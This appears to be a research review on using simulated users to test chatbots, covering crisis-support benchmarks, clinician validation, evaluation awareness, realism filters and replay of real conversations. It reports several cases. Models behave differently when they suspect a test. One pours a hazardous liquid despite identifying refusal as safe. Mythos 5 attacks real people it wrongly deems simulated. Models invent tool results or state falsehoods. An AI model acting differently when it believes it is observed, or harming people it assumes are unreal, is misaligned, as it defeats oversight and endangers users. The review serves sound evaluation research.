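The simplest way to simulate a person in distress is to write a description of one and have a model play the part. VERA-MH, a test by the mental-health company Spring Health of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, began with ten such descriptions and now has 100. Clinicians decided that 30% of the simulated users should be at high risk of suicide, 30% at medium, 30% at low and 10% at none. Within each group, the developers assigned traits such as age, isolation and money worries independently and at random. GPT-5.2 then wrote life stories, and clinicians checked the final list.

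Random assignment covers many combinations of traits, but not in realistic proportions, because isolation and money worries are probably more common among people at high risk. Steenstra and colleagues kept more of such links between traits in their 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. They used an analysis of US survey data that had sorted 1,484 people with alcohol dependence into five types, and created three patients of each type with different levels of readiness to change. They also simulated the more common types more often.

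Gemini 2.5 Pro plays these patients. After each message from an AI therapist, the model updates ten scores for feelings such as hopelessness and craving, chooses a way of coping, and then replies. Between weekly sessions, it writes a diary in which the patient may relapse, drop out of treatment or die by suicide.

Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, went further by mapping how a patient's problems feed one another. Anxiety, for example, may lead someone to avoid talking about their troubles, which leaves them more isolated and then more anxious. The researchers took 516 published psychotherapy cases, had GPT-5 expand each into six profiles, and trained a small model to draw a map from a profile. They trained a second model to play the patient, favouring conversations from which the first model could accurately redraw the map.

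This gives SimAI a closer connection to real patients than an invented persona has, but the connection is indirect. Case reports are clinicians' accounts of their patients, and the 423 conversations used in the first stage of training the second model were simulated.

Two other tests focus more on what the user does to the chatbot. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays all 30 vulnerable users. Its instructions are to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail, and it can end the conversation once it judges that it has succeeded.

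For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write 106 scenarios about people aged 13 to 17. When the chatbot asks a question, suggests outside help or sets a limit, the software copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different reply from the teenager. The teenager might agree to tell a parent in one copy and refuse in another. The researchers ran the resulting 983 versions on 18 chatbots, for a total of 32,555 conversations. Because the copies share the same history, they can compare replies with less risk of user drift.

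### Do the simulated users follow their instructions?

VERA-MH's simulated users only partly passed verification. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 conversations between the ten original users and three chatbots. Three clinicians read each conversation and judged how much danger the user was in and how openly the user talked about it. The researchers left out the judgements of one clinician who had helped to write the users' profiles.

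The clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the instructions 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, they rated the user at lower risk than the designers had intended. For openness, only 36.5% matched, about what guessing among the three levels would produce, so the instructions to be guarded or frank seem to have had little effect. Most mismatches were by one level, which would also be true of random errors on a three-level scale.

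A test can be badly misleading if its simulated users are more or less open about their distress than real users. In an invented example, a chatbot misses the danger in 2% of conversations where the user states it plainly and 40% of those where the user only hints at it. If one in five simulated users hints but four in five real users do, the test will show a failure rate of 9.6% when the real rate is 32.4%. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatches reduce confidence in VERA-MH, because chatbots have the most trouble recognising risk in guarded users.

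SAFE-Teen deals with part of this problem by using software to check that the simulated teenager gave the assigned kind of answer, such as a denial or a partial admission. How much the teenager disclosed affected failure rates less than whether they refused help or pushed back against a limit. But this comparison begins only after the chatbot has asked about what the teenager is hiding, so it can't show what happens when a hint is so faint that the chatbot never asks.

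Steenstra and colleagues ran a check they call psychometric validation, in which they gave each simulated patient standard clinical questionnaires and compared the answers with 26 traits in its description. Names and ages matched perfectly, and the correlation for hopelessness was 0.97. But the researchers had already told the model how hopeless each patient was, so the check is verification that the model followed the description rather than validation against real people. The check was incomplete even as verification. One reviewer noticed that a patient who was supposed to be actively changing his drinking habits sounded hopeless in conversation.

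### What a clinician's rating establishes

All five tests rely mainly on clinicians to show that their simulated users are realistic. The table gives average ratings out of 5, which are not directly comparable because the raters answered different questions.

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues (VERA-MH) | 5 clinicians at Spring Health | Whole conversations | 3.43 for how users presented their problems, 2.89 for how they communicated |
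| Weilnhammer and colleagues (SIM-VAIL) | 27 clinicians | Individual exchanges | 4.15 |
| Mock and colleagues (SAFE-Teen) | 4 clinicians | Five conversations with the chosen simulator | "Very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings, "mostly realistic" in 5 |
| Steenstra and colleagues (alcohol use disorder) | 6 professionals, 3 students | First sessions, with the patient's profile and private thoughts | 3.77 |
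| Li and colleagues (SimAI) | 30 professionals and trainees | Their own 15-minute interviews with the patient | 4.60 for authenticity |

The raters also noticed specific faults. VERA-MH's simulated users repeated themselves, which the developers have since tried to fix by giving them a better memory of the conversation. One reviewer of the simulated alcohol patients said the dialogue sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie", but thought this more plausible in text-based therapy because people feel freer to be dramatic when typing.

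The VERA-MH developers make the same point about their own ratings. Clinicians may be most familiar with therapy sessions, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot, so it is unclear what clinicians are comparing the simulated users with. SimAI's raters interviewed its simulated patients as a therapist would, so their high ratings apply to how the patients behave in therapy, but Li and colleagues then used these patients to test chatbots.

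Researchers who simulate groups of people rely on similar judgements. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which characters played by language models interact, for example on an imitation social network. Subjective checks, such as asking people whether the behaviour was believable, were the main evidence in 22 of the studies and the only checks in 15 of those.

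Larooij and Törnberg argue that such checks are easy to pass. People are poor at recognising AI-written text, especially when they can't compare it with a real one. TRACER's annotators could compare the two and nearly always spotted the simulated customer, but the simulated users in the table were all rated without a real one for comparison.

They also object that researchers often check something that has little to do with the simulation's purpose. For example, researchers may check that simulated posts read like real ones when the aim is to predict how people will react to a new algorithm. People testing crisis support could make the same mistake. A clinician may find a simulated user's despair convincing, but the test result could depend on whether the user admits to having a plan, or leaves when the chatbot suggests a helpline.

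Simulated patients may even get higher ratings for being stereotypical. When researchers ran the same profile several times, SimAI's patients varied more than those of three rival simulators. Clinicians rated SimAI's patients higher for authenticity but lower for staying in role (3.87, compared with 4.47 for the best rival). Li and colleagues suggest that believable variation may look like inconsistency. Several reviewers of the alcohol patients also praised them for matching their profiles. Real people rarely have every textbook symptom and do nothing unexpected, but a simulated patient like that could score well on such ratings.

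Clinicians are better placed to judge whether a message signals danger and whether the chatbot's reply is safe. When they rated the replies in VERA-MH, their agreement with one another was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-4o acted as the judge, its agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. But in 27.5% of the disagreements between clinicians, one rated the reply as best practice and another as potentially very harmful.

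Clinicians can therefore confirm that a failed conversation contains a believable cry for help and a bad answer. Their ratings are also a form of face validation, which is useful for catching obvious faults. But the ratings don't show that simulated users behave like real people in crisis or vary as much. On NASA's scale, these tests would probably reach level 1 for validation, since higher levels require results to match measurements or a better simulation.

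### What the tests have found

Despite these limits, the tests have found serious faults. In half of the 90 VERA-MH conversations, GPT-4o judged that the chatbot had failed to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. In two, the chatbot gave information about possible suicide methods. Steenstra and colleagues report that AI therapists validated patients' delusions and failed to calm suicidal crises.

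SAFE-Teen found similar problems in newer chatbots. They failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases, even with an added instruction identifying the user as a teenager and telling them to put safety first. The same instruction cut failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. In one conversation, Grok 4.7 noted in its saved reasoning that the teenager was still thinking about self-harm, but chose not to ask about it. Its developer can fix this without knowing how many real teenagers would have had the same conversation.

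Simulated tests are also cheap enough to run before a chatbot is released. The VERA-MH developers estimate that a full test of one chatbot costs about $220. Without simulated tests, a small company with no clinical partners may not test its chatbot at all.

Li and colleagues offer some evidence that these failures are not specific to one simulator. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 showed different levels of risk in long conversations with 42 simulated users, and the failures resembled those psychologists had found by playing vulnerable users themselves. This agreement is encouraging, but the psychologists were also imitating patients, so it could reflect shared ideas about how such patients behave.

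SAFE-Teen's overall failure rates, 43.3% without the added instruction and 24.9% with it, need more caution. A chatbot fails a safety criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario, so adding versions tends to increase the rate. The comparisons are easier to interpret. Without the added instruction, pushing back against a limit raised failures by 11.8 percentage points for mental-health diagnosis and 9.7 points for advice on medication. But to predict how often such failures would happen in real use, researchers would need to know how often teenagers push back.

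Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", because 30 simulated users cannot represent everyone. This is reasonable as a claim about how many kinds of failure exist, since the test probably missed some. But failures may be less common in ordinary use than in the test, because most people are not trying to make the chatbot fail.

### Stereotypes and false reassurance

Simulated patients can misrepresent people in ways that are hard to correct. Larooij and Törnberg note that language models often exaggerate stereotypes when playing members of a group. To reduce this risk, VERA-MH does not specify its users' race and withholds their names from the model. This may avoid caricature, but then the test can't show whether a chatbot is worse at recognising despair in some groups than in others. That is a serious omission, because the customer-service assistant in Seshadri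 and colleagues' study did worse with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

VERA-MH also has no simulated users under 18, and its developers say the users mainly reflect the population and values of the United States. A chatbot could pass the test and still respond badly to a 15-year-old, or to someone from a culture where people allude to suicide differently.

A good score may also depend on which model plays the user. When Claude models played SIM-VAIL's users and judged the conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 for concerning behaviour, on a scale from 1 (none) to 10. When GPT-5 did both, the score rose to 1.9, which was still lower than any other chatbot's score in the original test. Because the user and the judge changed together, we can't tell which change raised the score.

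In another experiment, the researchers took conversations in which a chatbot had given a concerning reply, rewrote the user's previous message to be calmer, and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning. A test could therefore miss failures that would occur in real use if its simulated users are systematically calmer than real ones, or ask for harmful things less directly.

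### What evidence researchers could collect

Researchers already have access to some real conversations. Bentley and colleagues cite a 2026 study of mental-health AI safety that used 20,000 of them. They also propose using real conversations to check how realistic VERA-MH's simulated users are and whether its scores remain valid outside simulation. The second check would need little new software, because VERA-MH's judge can already score conversations from other sources.

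People could also donate their chat histories after they recover. They could give informed consent, remove identifying details and explain what they had been hiding at the time. But people who recover and volunteer are likely to differ from those who do not, so donated conversations would probably miss many of the worst cases. De-identified company records would include more of these cases. Removing names is not enough to protect these users, because a description of a family or workplace can identify someone. Researchers would therefore need ethical approval and would have to study the text under tight restrictions.

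People who have been through a crisis could also judge the simulated users. They know what they typed or decided not to type, which a clinician may never have seen. Some already contributed to VERA-MH during a public consultation on its design. Researchers could show them real and simulated messages side by side and offer mental-health support, as Spring Health did for its clinicians. Young adults could likewise judge SAFE-Teen's simulated replies, which no adolescent has checked.

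OpenAI could provide the most useful data without publishing any conversations. It must already have had a way to identify conversations about suicide to produce its figure of 1.2 million. It could also report how many of these users hinted at suicidal thoughts before stating them plainly, how many denied having them when asked, and how many stopped replying after the chatbot suggested a helpline. Developers could then compare their simulated users with these figures.

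## Does the assistant behave the same when the user is simulated?

An assistant may work out from the messages it receives that no real person is writing to it. Recognizing this, or saying that it suspects it, is called evaluation awareness. If the assistant then behaves better than it would with real people, the test will make it look safer than it is. Testers may not be able to tell what the assistant has noticed.

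### Suspecting a test and acting on it

An assistant can suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though it did not necessarily believe that it was. Because so few cases remain in which the model did not suspect a test, testers can hardly compare how it behaves with and without that suspicion.

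An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to Anthropic figures cited by the Institute for Security and Technology. The two percentages come from different tests, so they do not show a trend.

Anthropic has also tried to measure whether awareness affects what its models do. In its audits, an investigator with tools for examining a model's internal workings reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

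These figures don't show what the models would have done if they hadn't suspected a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. A model that suspects a test might refuse a request it would normally accept, or do something reckless because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Nobody can correct the results without knowing which is more common.

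Test awareness can also distort comparisons between models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 audit sessions per model and says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. But if a new model adjusts its behaviour to tests more often than the old one, it could score better without being safer in real use.

*SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots, and it compared how they acted with and without signs that they suspected a test. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they appeared to suspect a test. Suspicion may have made the models more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may have prompted both suspicion and caution.

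In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then guessed that it was probably meant to pour the liquid, and did so. A model that suspects it is being tested can therefore still behave badly, even when it has identified the safe answer.

A model can also mistake real people for simulated ones. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

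The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Suppose an assistant tells Ruth to take the ibuprofen after noting that she is probably not real. The tester should still count this as a failure, because the assistant could also mistake a real patient for a simulated one. Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for a test that finds no failures.

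### What gives a simulated user away

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines the clues that distinguish a test from a real conversation. The researchers used Petri, in which an auditor model plays the user, to test for sycophancy. A judge model then read each test conversation beside a real one from WildChat, in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation, and tried to identify which was the test.

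When the judge was right, its reasoning often mentioned that the scenario seemed designed to test harmful content, that the story developed too neatly, or that the user behaved unrealistically, for example by writing detailed, coherent messages during a supposed crisis.

The researchers then gave the auditor a tool for writing more lifelike messages. The judge mistook the simulated opening message for the real one in 47% of comparisons, up from 23% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%. But whole conversations were no harder to recognise as simulated. Convincing teenage spelling will not hide the test if each of Callum's messages moves him one tidy step closer to a crash diet.

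The judge often flagged harmful subjects as suspicious in real conversations too, but it rarely flagged a neat story or an unrealistic user in them. Testers can't remove the harmful subject from a safety test, so the storyline is probably the better thing to fix. The evidence covers only five sycophancy scenarios, with ten conversations per scenario for each version of the auditor. The judge also knew that one of the two conversations was a test, and an assistant in the middle of a conversation doesn't have that information.

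### Filtering out the clues

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an optional realism filter for Petri. Another model checks what the auditor is about to send, such as a user's message or an invented tool result. If it looks implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it before the assistant sees it.

The filter must keep unusual details that the test needs. For example, a test of whether an assistant misuses secret information has to give it that information. Anthropic calls this a task-driven clue. Clues that the test does not need, such as an implausible user or contradictory tool results, are environment-driven. The boundary between the two is not always clear, so the filter sometimes removes too much or too little.

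Anthropic also rewrote Petri's scenarios by hand, adding specific names and places, making opportunities for misbehaviour subtler, and placing them later. It tested the filter and the rewritten scenarios on ten models. For the Claude models, the filter alone cut the rate of voiced awareness of being tested by a median of 37.2%, the rewritten scenarios alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. A 47.3% reduction would lower a model's rate from 20% of conversations to about 10.5%.

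Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, which were now buried among ordinary details. A tester could easily mistake this for better behaviour. Before counting such a conversation as a pass, the tester should check that the assistant noticed the opportunity.

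In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of the tool, the filter is off by default. When testers turn it on, the threshold is a realism score of 0.6 unless they change it. Published results should therefore include the filter settings, since two teams running the same scenarios may have used quite different simulated users.

Another Anthropic experiment gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code from deployed systems. In tests for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score, a judge mistook the test for the real conversation in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly.

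Recognising a test may have had little effect on how the models behaved, which could explain these results. But even the improved tests were usually recognisable, so the models may still have noticed them. Anthropic had no concrete evidence of how much the Petri changes reduced evaluation awareness that models don't voice, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness, voiced or not, may be more common than the company believes.

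The realism measure is unreliable. *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* found that the same transcript could win or lose depending on whether the judge saw it first or second. Judges that recognised a test when they read it alone became less certain when they saw a second transcript. An assistant sees only its own conversation, so it may recognise a test that scored well in paired comparisons.

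### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid many of these clues by using messages that real people have already written. In an OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent, anonymised conversations with the old model and have the new model write one reply to each. They search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then finalise the grading instructions and count how often each kind occurs. They use these rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, then check the forecast by grading real conversations in the same way.

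The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used GPT-5 to grade the replies.

The accuracy figures given earlier for predicting the direction of large changes, 92% for replay and 54% for OpenAI's difficult prompts, come from only 13 changes. Replay predicted 12 of them correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. The difficult prompts were real messages that had made earlier models misbehave, rather than hand-written ones.

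Three of the six errors from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without these three cases, replay would score nine out of ten and the difficult prompts seven. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Replay looks better, but by less than the headline percentages suggest.

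The forecasts of actual rates varied widely in quality. The table shows some of those for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as fact something its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
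| Encouraging harmful dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that the rate of invented tool results would triple, which could not have been predicted from the previous model's rate. But it also predicted that the new model would encourage dependence less often, and the real rate more than doubled. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so forecasts could be wrong by a factor of two or three and still correlate strongly with the real rates.

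Replay was most useful when behaviour changed, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. With GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was for eight of them. It was closer for only three of the other nine.

The researchers published their forecasts and statistical tests before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026. In April, they improved their method and replaced the forecasts, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later corrected two errors that had both favoured replay. After these corrections, replay still forecast rates better than the difficult prompts did, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation.

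Replay can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. The calculator trick first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that searching replayed conversations would have exposed it before release. This is encouraging, but the evidence is one fairly common fault, found in retrospect.

### Do models recognise a replay?

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with traditional tests, including maths exams, coding tasks and tests for scheming. They measured awareness in three ways.

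| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked directly, classified the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning stated that it was in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasoned about how people were overseeing or grading it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The copy of GPT-5.2 identified traditional tests mainly by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified often involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

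These replays used GPT-5.2's own earlier conversations, which should be the easiest case. A new model inherits replies in another model's style, and the mismatch might lead it to treat the conversation as a test. But GPT-5.4 stated that it was in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replayed replies, compared with 2.2 in real use, so the change of model does not seem to have made such statements much more common.

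The study doesn't show how easily a model would recognise a simulated user such as Ruth, because the traditional tests were not long chats with simulated users. Ruth's messages don't look like exam questions, though her conversation might still unfold too neatly to seem real.

### What replay cannot do

When a tester replays a recorded conversation, the user's messages are still replies to the old assistant. Suppose a real patient like Ruth talked to an old assistant that warned her firmly about bleeding. A tester can replay her first message to see whether the new assistant also warns her. The tester can also replay her third message, but by then the conversation contains two firm warnings from the old assistant. If the new assistant's first warning was milder, she might have taken the tablets and left, or asked how many were safe, but the recording contains neither response.

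Testing for harms that develop over several replies, such as growing dependence or a delusion that the assistant gradually reinforces, requires a live or simulated user. *CompanionSafe* checks for this build-up by generating 1,300 conversations at each of four lengths, from one to seven turns, and comparing how often they become unsafe.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in early experiments, so a single reply may be enough to estimate average rates across ordinary conversations. This is weaker evidence about rare conversations that go wrong slowly. Replay underestimated GPT-5.4's encouragement of dependence by a factor of three, but the study doesn't show whether the missing turns contributed to the error.

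Replay can also miss rare failures. If something goes wrong once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including a case. OpenAI's sample also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed it to use their data for improving models. People may well prefer temporary chats for their most sensitive problems. A company that has served only adults has no conversations with teenagers to replay, so it would still need Callum or real teenagers.

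Assistants that use tools are harder to test, because the new model may take actions that the old one never took. The researchers had another model invent the tool results. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, a judge mistook the simulated work for the real work 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%.

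Outside testers usually have to rely on public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public dataset, their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less. That is better than guessing but a weak basis for choosing between them.

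Testers can combine replay with simulation by starting from a real conversation and letting a simulated user take over after the new assistant's first reply. Some of Anthropic's audits already continue real sessions in which a model had behaved destructively or recklessly. The opening is as realistic as the recording, but in later turns the simulated user can still become too patient, too tidy or too easy to recognise as simulated.

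## Can better prompts or training close the gap?

Developers have tried to make simulated users less patient and tidy by rewriting their instructions, limiting what they know, and training them on real people's messages. Training has helped most, especially with how simulated users write and when they end a conversation. But most of the evidence is about whether simulated users resemble people, and much less is about whether tests give the same results with them as with real people.

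### Telling the model to act like a person

The simplest method is to list a model's telltale habits in the prompt and tell it to avoid them. *MemAudit* (2026), a test of assistants' long-term memory, instructs its simulated user not to thank the assistant every turn and allows it to write in fragments. Researchers who have measured the effect of such rules have found it disappointing.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to spread its request over several messages, keep them short and make occasional typos. They ran its opening messages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. On average, Pangram gave GPT-4o's messages a 3% chance of being written by a human, compared with 90% for real users' messages.

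Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt based on the differences they had found between simulated customers and real people. In it, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tried the prompt on 50 customer-service tasks.

| Behaviour | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
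| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages asking for clarification | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Messages expressing doubt | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages proposing something else instead | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The first three behaviours moved closer to the human rates, but the other four moved further away. The User-Sim Index, which combines behaviour, ratings and success rates, fell from 70.9 to 64.6, mostly because the score for reactions to errors fell from 73.6 to 50.1 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Although the prompt included an instruction to express frustration, the model expressed less emotion than before.

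Zhou and colleagues tested only one prompt on one model, and they do not conclude that prompting can never work. But Chen had a similar problem with simulated parents. Allowing them to be curt improved their average interest, but the wrong parents became reluctant.

### Describing a particular person

Another approach is to give the model more information about the person it is playing. Profiles improved some of the results in SimulatorArena, and filling in missing traits can reduce user drift, although the wrong traits can increase it. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write more useful profiles:

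1. The model reads a conversation and describes the user's task and, separately, how the user behaves.
2. Another model plays the user from that description.
3. A judge model compares the two conversations and explains what the description missed.
4. The first model rewrites the description, and the researchers train it to produce the better version straight away.

The descriptions became more concrete. For example, they might include the detail that a person adds requirements one at a time, rather than the label "goal-oriented". On 700 test conversations, the judge's average score for how closely the simulated user matched the original rose from 3.41 to 4.95 out of 10. Descriptions by GPT-5.5, a much larger model without this training, scored 3.90.

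These scores probably overstate performance on new conversations, because each description came from the same conversation the simulated user was trying to reproduce. In 200 of the 700 cases, the original user was also simulated. For a harder test, the researchers took 147 people with two conversations each and combined the task from one with the description of behaviour from the other. This worked only modestly better than using a stranger's description. But a stranger's description was better than none, so part of the benefit seems to come from general guidance on how people use chatbots, which a tester could use without data on the person being simulated.

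### Limiting what the user knows

Simulated users often use information that the person they are playing wouldn't have. *ToolSandbox* (2024), a test of assistants that use software tools, partly addressed this by adding a "knowledge boundary" to the simulated user's instructions, stating what the user should and should not know. When the instructions lacked both this boundary and an example conversation, the simulated user's messages more often included made-up facts, such as the text of a reminder it had asked to postpone. But instructions cannot remove what a model learned in training, which was probably a problem when Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge.

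In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils, most of them between 8 and 11, on a reading test. The pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly. Six models told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, who might make mistakes, scored between 95.6% and 98.5%.

The researchers then limited the models' memory. Each model read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and then had to answer from those notes without the text. With Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between the simulated and real average scores fell from 27.9 to 3.7 points, close to the 2.6-point difference between two groups of real pupils. With GPT-5.4, a more capable model, it fell only from 28.7 to 12.9 points.

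The memory limit was much less successful at predicting which questions pupils would find hard. Question difficulty correlated at 0.90 between the two groups of real pupils. Between pupils and Llama, the correlation was 0.24 without the limit and 0.30 with it. Random guessing did better, at 0.41, probably because questions with more possible answers are harder for both children and random guessers. When Llama could choose two facts after seeing each question, the correlation rose to 0.46, but its average score was 23.8 points too high.

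Balog and Bakken also tried changing correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched the pupils'. The simulated wrong answers then had almost no correlation with which questions the pupils found hard. A safety tester who made a simulated patient forgetful could likewise match the number of misunderstandings real patients have without matching what they misunderstand.

The method also suits a reading test better than medical advice. Software can delete a story from the model's instructions, but not what the model learned in training, such as the danger of taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner. A memory limit might make Ruth forget half of the assistant's warning, but it would not make her as ignorant of medicine as many patients are. Real users also learn during the conversation. *KnowSim* (2026) simulates this learning and points out that an ordinary profile sets only what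 users know at the start.

### Training on real users' messages

Most simulated users are models that companies have trained to be helpful assistants. Naous and colleagues instead built UserLM-8B from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They trained it on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, giving it a short summary of what each person wanted and teaching it to write the person's next message or end the conversation.

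Pangram rated UserLM-8B's opening messages 80% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM-8B was also much better at ending conversations where real people had, scoring 63.5 to GPT-4o's 1.4 on a 0-to-100 scale that penalises both missed and premature endings. When the assistant said it didn't know an answer and asked the user to supply it, UserLM-8B stayed in the user role 94% of the time. GPT-4o did so 39% of the time and otherwise started answering its own question.

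On maths and coding tasks, the assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they did not run the tasks with people. UserLM-8B also left out more of the necessary information than GPT-4o and often added extra requirements, so it may have caused some of the failures.

Zhou and colleagues did have human results for comparison, and in their customer-service test UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index. None of the four specialised models scored above 67.2, and the best general-purpose model scored much higher. UserLM-8B sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. The researchers think this is because these models follow complicated instructions poorly. That is plausible, since all four are small and UserLM-8B learned from brief summaries, whereas the instructions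 for a τ-bench customer may include several requests and a preference about what to do if the shop refuses one.

HumanLM had the lowest score. Wu, Choi and colleagues (*HumanLM*, 2026) trained it to work out a person's state of mind before writing. They argue that copying someone's wording is a poor goal because the same person could express a thought in many ways. The model therefore first describes aspects such as the person's beliefs, goals, emotions and stance, and a judge model scores these descriptions against what the person wrote.

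HumanLM scored on average 16.3% higher than the best alternative across six kinds of writing, including book reviews and emails. For chats with assistants, the gain was only 4.3%, from 5.83 to 6.08 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues tested a version trained on Reddit discussions of personal problems, so its low score is weak evidence of how well the method would work with training on customer-service conversations.

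### Separating tuning from validation

The FDA's distinction between calibration (tuning a simulation) and validation applies to all these methods. Suppose a company tries 20 prompts for a simulated customer and keeps the one that best matches 1,000 real transcripts. Part of that match will be luck. To find out how good the prompt is, the company has to test it on transcripts it has not yet used. If it then revises the prompt to fit those transcripts too, it will need new ones to test the revised prompt.

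Zhou and colleagues recommend improving a simulated user with one set of human conversations and evaluating it with another. They did not train any model on data from their own 451 participants, but they based their new prompt on differences found in the same study. An improvement would therefore have been weak evidence that the prompt worked more widely. The new prompt did worse despite this advantage, which makes the negative result more convincing.

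Developers of the other methods separated their data to different degrees.

| Method | What the developers kept separate | What the test still shared with the tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | The number of facts came from research on human memory, not from the pupils' answers | No pupil data |
| UserLM-8B | No person appeared in both the training and the test data, and some tests used a different collection of chats | Other tests used WildChat, the source of the training data |
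| HumanLM, on chats | A different model judged the test | The test messages came from later in the conversations used for training |
| UserRepGen-4B | The test used new conversations and a different judge | Each description came from the conversation it was meant to reproduce |

### Training a model to please a judge

A judge model can cause the same problem as reused data. If the same judge rewards a simulated user during training and scores it afterward, the simulated user can score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

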